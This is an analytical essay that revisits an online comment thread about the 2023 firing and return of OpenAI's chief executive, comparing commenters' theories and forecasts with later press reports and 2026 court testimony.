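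In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, and her co-authors published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot until after ChatGPT came out. When Altman confronted her, she defended the paper, though she later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might read it. In December, The New Yorker reported that Altman had then approached other directors one by one about replacing her. When they discussed these conversations with each other, some felt that he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. The New York Times reported that he had misrepresented McCauley's position in this way. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

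Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported removing Toner. Within weeks of doing so, he voted with her to remove Altman. This makes it hard to see the four directors as an established group united by concern about safety.

Gwern inferred a fuller account from press reports. None of the four directors has confirmed it as a whole. In Gwern's version, the board had split evenly and could not agree on new members. Altman thought he had Sutskever's support and moved against Toner, because her departure would let him fill the empty seats with allies. Sutskever then changed sides, and the four directors used their majority before they could lose it. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Sutskever was in a Slack channel where, shortly before the firing, executives discussed cutting OpenAI's links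 to effective altruism. Gwern took this discussion as the moment Sutskever switched.

Another commenter asked why there was any hurry, since Toner was safe if she had Sutskever's vote, and even without it Altman would have had only three votes out of six. Gwern answered that Altman would never have forced an open vote and was using the paper as leverage to push her out quietly. That is plausible, and it would explain why Altman sounded out the other directors individually. He would also have cared what each director believed the others thought.

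Sutskever's later testimony supports part of Gwern's account. The make-up of the board mattered a great deal to him, and he expected Altman to thwart any attempt to remove him if he heard about it. But Sutskever had considered the firing for a year and compiled a 52-page memo, so he did not switch sides because of a Slack conversation two days beforehand. Gwern also wrote that The New Yorker had "confirmed" that Altman's attempted coup caused the hasty firing, but the passage Gwern quoted showed only that Altman had tried to replace Toner. The Washington Post reported that complaints from senior employees, unrelated to Toner, were a major factor in the decision. The dispute over Toner probably explains the haste better than it explains the decision.

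### Why Sutskever changed his mind

Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that by Monday morning Sutskever was saying he "deeply" regretted his role. Some people took this as a sign that the board never had a case. A commenter on Mowshowitz's digest pointed out that Sutskever had apologized for harm to the company but had not said the board was wrong about Altman.

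That reading has held up well. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. Reuters reported that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and the staff. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. Ortutay and O'Brien reported from the trial that he signed the staff letter to try to save the company.

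Money could also have influenced him, since he owned a valuable stake in OpenAI. He testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not concerned about losing it, but his lawyer wouldn't let him say what it was worth. His word is not strong evidence on this point.

Sutskever's reversal counts against the idea that he had seen something frightening in the laboratory, since a scientist who thought Altman was about to cause a catastrophe would be unlikely to ask for him back. But by Monday the alternative was Altman running much the same team inside Microsoft, without a nonprofit board above him, and even a very worried person might have preferred to have him at OpenAI.

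### The talks with Anthropic

After the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. One commenter suspected that the board had planned this all along to slow the race between the two companies, and that it had to remove Altman first because he and Anthropic's founders were on bad terms.

Sutskever's testimony gives little support to the theory that the board fired Altman to bring about a merger with Anthropic. He placed the merger proposal on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing and said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly". Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call with the board. Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it. He had pushed for Altman's removal longer than any other director, so if the purpose was a merger, he either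 didn't know or was working against his own wishes.

Sutskever recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of a merger with Anthropic, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reported that she publicly called part of his account false. She denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute also wrote that Sutskever had identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but in the deposition he said he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

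OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties could have made it easier for Toner to talk to Anthropic, but they don't show that she voted to fire Altman for its benefit. The directors had lost their chief executive and were in danger of losing their staff, so they had reason to listen to anyone who could run the company. If they were willing to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, that would suggest they cared more about the mission than about OpenAI's independence, but recollections differ on whether they were willing.

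### How far the explanations fit together

The thread mostly treated safety and power as competing explanations, though the board's job was to use its power to protect safety. The directors couldn't do that job if Altman could choose them or control what they knew. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever could therefore object to his manoeuvres both because they were the targets and because they thought a nonprofit needed a board that could say no. They may have weighed these reasons differently, and D'Angelo's reasons are the least clear. Money seems to explain Altman's return better than his firing. Microsoft's offer and the employees' shares helped bring him back, but there is little sign that the directors fired him for making OpenAI too profitable.

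The evidence poorly supports the simple version of the safety explanation, that the board fired Altman for releasing products too quickly. The directors replaced him with one of his own product leaders, so they would probably have kept an equally commercial chief executive whom they trusted. It is less clear whether they would have acted so drastically against a chief executive who misled them if they had thought the company less dangerous.

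## What commenters predicted and what happened

Most forecasts that included a date or a price came from journalists and betting sites that commenters quoted. Commenters' own predictions were usually vaguer and concerned the direction of OpenAI or the AI industry. Several assumed that Altman would not return.

### A new company by Monday

Kara Swisher bet, in a tweet that a commenter pasted, that Altman would "have a new company up by Monday". He didn't, but Microsoft was preparing one for him. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, went through more than 200 documents from Musk v. Altman and found that Microsoft's lawyers spent that Saturday setting up a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence". They had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday morning. Nadella sent Altman the plan on Saturday evening, and Altman replied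 "kk", but he went back to OpenAI instead.

One commenter expected Altman to "open up a new AI company", without saying when. Altman has not started a rival to OpenAI in the three years since.

The reports that Altman might return were more accurate. A commenter had warned that the sources seemed to be his supporters, which was sensible because his allies gained from making his return look likely. But there were real talks about his return. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning, Altman answered that he was on a board call, probably with OpenAI's directors. The commenter who kept the running list of updates recorded the possible return, then replaced it on Sunday night with "Emmett Shear is interim CEO; Sam won't return". This accurately summarized the news at the time, but OpenAI announced Altman's return two days later.

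Another commenter was "pretty sure" that OpenAI would release new information within a week or two, and someone else looked forward to "the inevitable Matt Levine article". Levine published "Who Controls OpenAI?" on the Monday after the firing. Both predictions were almost bound to come true, so neither is evidence of forecasting skill.

### The prediction markets

Commenters linked to at least three prediction markets. One commenter clarified that two of them were different markets, one belonging to someone called Nathan and the other by Sophia Wisdom, and described Wisdom's as "currently the largest one by far". Stored copies of the thread are missing both embedded markets, so the exact questions, the prices readers saw and the results were not found.

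Wisdom's market was probably the giant one on why the board had fired Altman, which drew about 1.7 million units of play money on the betting site Manifold. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a review of forecasts on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used it as an example of how hard it is to bet on "why" questions. Anyone could add an answer, so people added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", which split the odds. The creator also had to disqualify an answer that merely repeated the board's statement.

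By early December, the leading answers were all versions of much the same explanation, that the directors thought Altman was manipulating them to get rid of Toner. Traders also favoured this explanation in a second market, which had a fixed list of answers that didn't overlap. Later testimony suggests that it was part of the reason but that traders gave it too much weight, since the directors described a longer pattern of conduct. Traders did well to doubt that Q* had anything to do with the firing. They seem to have done worse in rejecting a rumour that OpenAI's board had tried to merge with another company. Sutskever has since testified to the talks with Anthropic.

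Traders were no better than commenters at predicting Altman's return. The day after the firing, Manifold users thought he would probably not be back within a year and would most likely found another company. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, the question *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* resolved "Yes" with the community at 99 per cent. Forecasters could have reached that figure after he was back, so it isn't evidence that they predicted his return.

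The most ambitious market was Jonas Vollmer's *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* (2023). Vollmer planned to settle it by polling people he trusted on the subject, and to count all the firing's consequences, including Altman's return. It stood at 20 per cent in September 2024. Some bettors thought the affair had shown regulators that AI companies couldn't govern themselves. Others thought it had strengthened Altman and turned the technology industry against people worried about AI risk. A poll couldn't show what would have happened if the board hadn't fired Altman.

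The third market in the thread was partly a joke. A commenter quoted an old interview in which Altman explained why he had decided against running for governor of California, and added, "Now he's free to run for governor of California in 2026". The link's address shows that the market was about whether he would run, but its price and resolution were not found either. There is no sign that he did. KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor’s Race?* named Xavier Becerra, Steve Hilton and Tom Steyer as the leaders in the last polls before the June 2026 primary. In May 2026, Altman testified in an Oakland court as OpenAI's chief executive.

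### Whether Microsoft made a threat

After talks about Altman's return began, one commenter guessed that Microsoft had "probably threatened to pull its investments and compute". The commenter predicted that if Microsoft did so, OpenAI would be short of money and staff, and a new company led by Altman would overtake it.

No evidence has emerged that Microsoft threatened to withhold computing credits, but the guess was reasonable because OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. Forbes also reported that Saturday that investors hoped Microsoft would withhold the credits to put pressure on the board. Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that he had not demanded Altman's reinstatement. Wang reported that, according to Nadella, Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Nadella had good reason to play down the pressure, since Musk was suing Microsoft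 for allegedly helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. But Musk's lawyers had obtained Microsoft's private messages, and GeekWire's long account of them includes no threat to cut off money or computing power.

Such a threat would also have been dangerous for Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Nadella told the court that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had sent scarce computing power there instead of to its own AI teams. That weekend, he was trying to reassure customers that their services would keep running.

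Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. It estimated that hiring them would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the pay and unvested shares they would be giving up. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella told the jury, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. The commenter was therefore right that the board could lose its company to Altman and Microsoft, but probably wrong about the method, because Microsoft didn't need to switch anything off once the staff had that offer.

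Microsoft also had a say in who replaced the directors. On 21 November Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Scott gave Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, a "strong strong no", GeekWire reported after the court released the names. Nadella opposed Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024.

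Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. This has some support, since Lawrence Summers joined even though Smith had called him "so mercurial" and thought it "too risky" to let him decide Altman's future. But it was Altman who overruled Smith, telling Microsoft's executives that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he wanted to save the company. Altman was going through the list of his future supervisors with OpenAI's biggest investor, which is remarkable given that the board had fired him.

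### Investors and the nonprofit

One commenter expected investors to "take the non-profit status of these companies more seriously going forwards". The prediction is too vague to score, because investors could take nonprofit control seriously either by respecting it or by trying to get rid of it.

Investors mostly tried to loosen the nonprofit's control over OpenAI. On the Monday after the firing, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft wanted changes to OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Questions about governance followed Altman through his later fundraising, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would give up its capped-profit structure. Altman had wanted to separate the company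 from the nonprofit entirely, but a revised plan in May 2025 separated them only partially. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025.

Microsoft had to agree too, because its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure. The deal closed on 28 October 2025 and turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may pursue goals besides profit. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became a minority shareholder but kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors.

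The nonprofit is still formally in charge, but its board is nearly the same as the company's. In May 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Nadella admitted under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

The restructuring also ended the board's sole power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, a power that had worried Microsoft. An independent panel of experts must now verify any such claim, Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

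Another commenter had expected money to "flock to for profit AGI labs", and within days claimed, prematurely, to have been "vindicated a bit". Anthropic and Musk's xAI raised billions of dollars in 2024, but so did OpenAI, which its nonprofit still controlled. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in the October 2025 deal and at $852 billion by the time of the trial. Because investors were keen on AI companies of every legal form, the growth of the for-profit ones is poor evidence that the firing drove money towards them.

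### Safety, capabilities and products

One commenter guessed that with Altman gone, OpenAI would "keep pushing ahead on both safety and capabilities, but not so much on commercialization". Only the part about capabilities came true. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026.

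In May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which it had created to work on the problem that most worried LessWrong. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left the company that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups and continued to do safety research. Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in protest at Altman's firing, replaced Sutskever as chief scientist.

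Calling this forecast a plain failure would be a little unfair, since it assumed a change of leadership, which lasted only five days. It would probably have been wrong under Shear too, because he also wanted to sell OpenAI's models. The commercial pressure was older than the dispute. According to Murati's notes from 2022, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment.

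### A card the board could play once

"Firing Sam Altman was really a one time use card," a commenter wrote when it looked as if the board had lost. The commenter thought the move made sense only for a company on the verge of AGI. The prediction soon held for the four directors who fired him, since three of them lost their seats. It can't be judged for OpenAI's board in general, because it has no deadline and the new directors may never have wanted to fire him. The new directors put him back on the board in March 2024, and he was still chief executive in late 2026. The Foundation's directors can still remove him, but they know that last time most of the staff threatened to quit and Microsoft offered to hire them.

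The next serious attempt to remove Altman came from outside OpenAI, when Musk asked a court to take Altman and Brockman off the board, undo the for-profit structure and award about $150 billion in damages. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury unanimously rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. The jury found that he had sued after the three-year time limit. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

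The verdict did not resolve whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him, because the jurors were not asked to decide either question. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves, and the jury never reached the merits of either claim. Musk's lawyers used the events of November 2023 to attack Altman's honesty as a witness.
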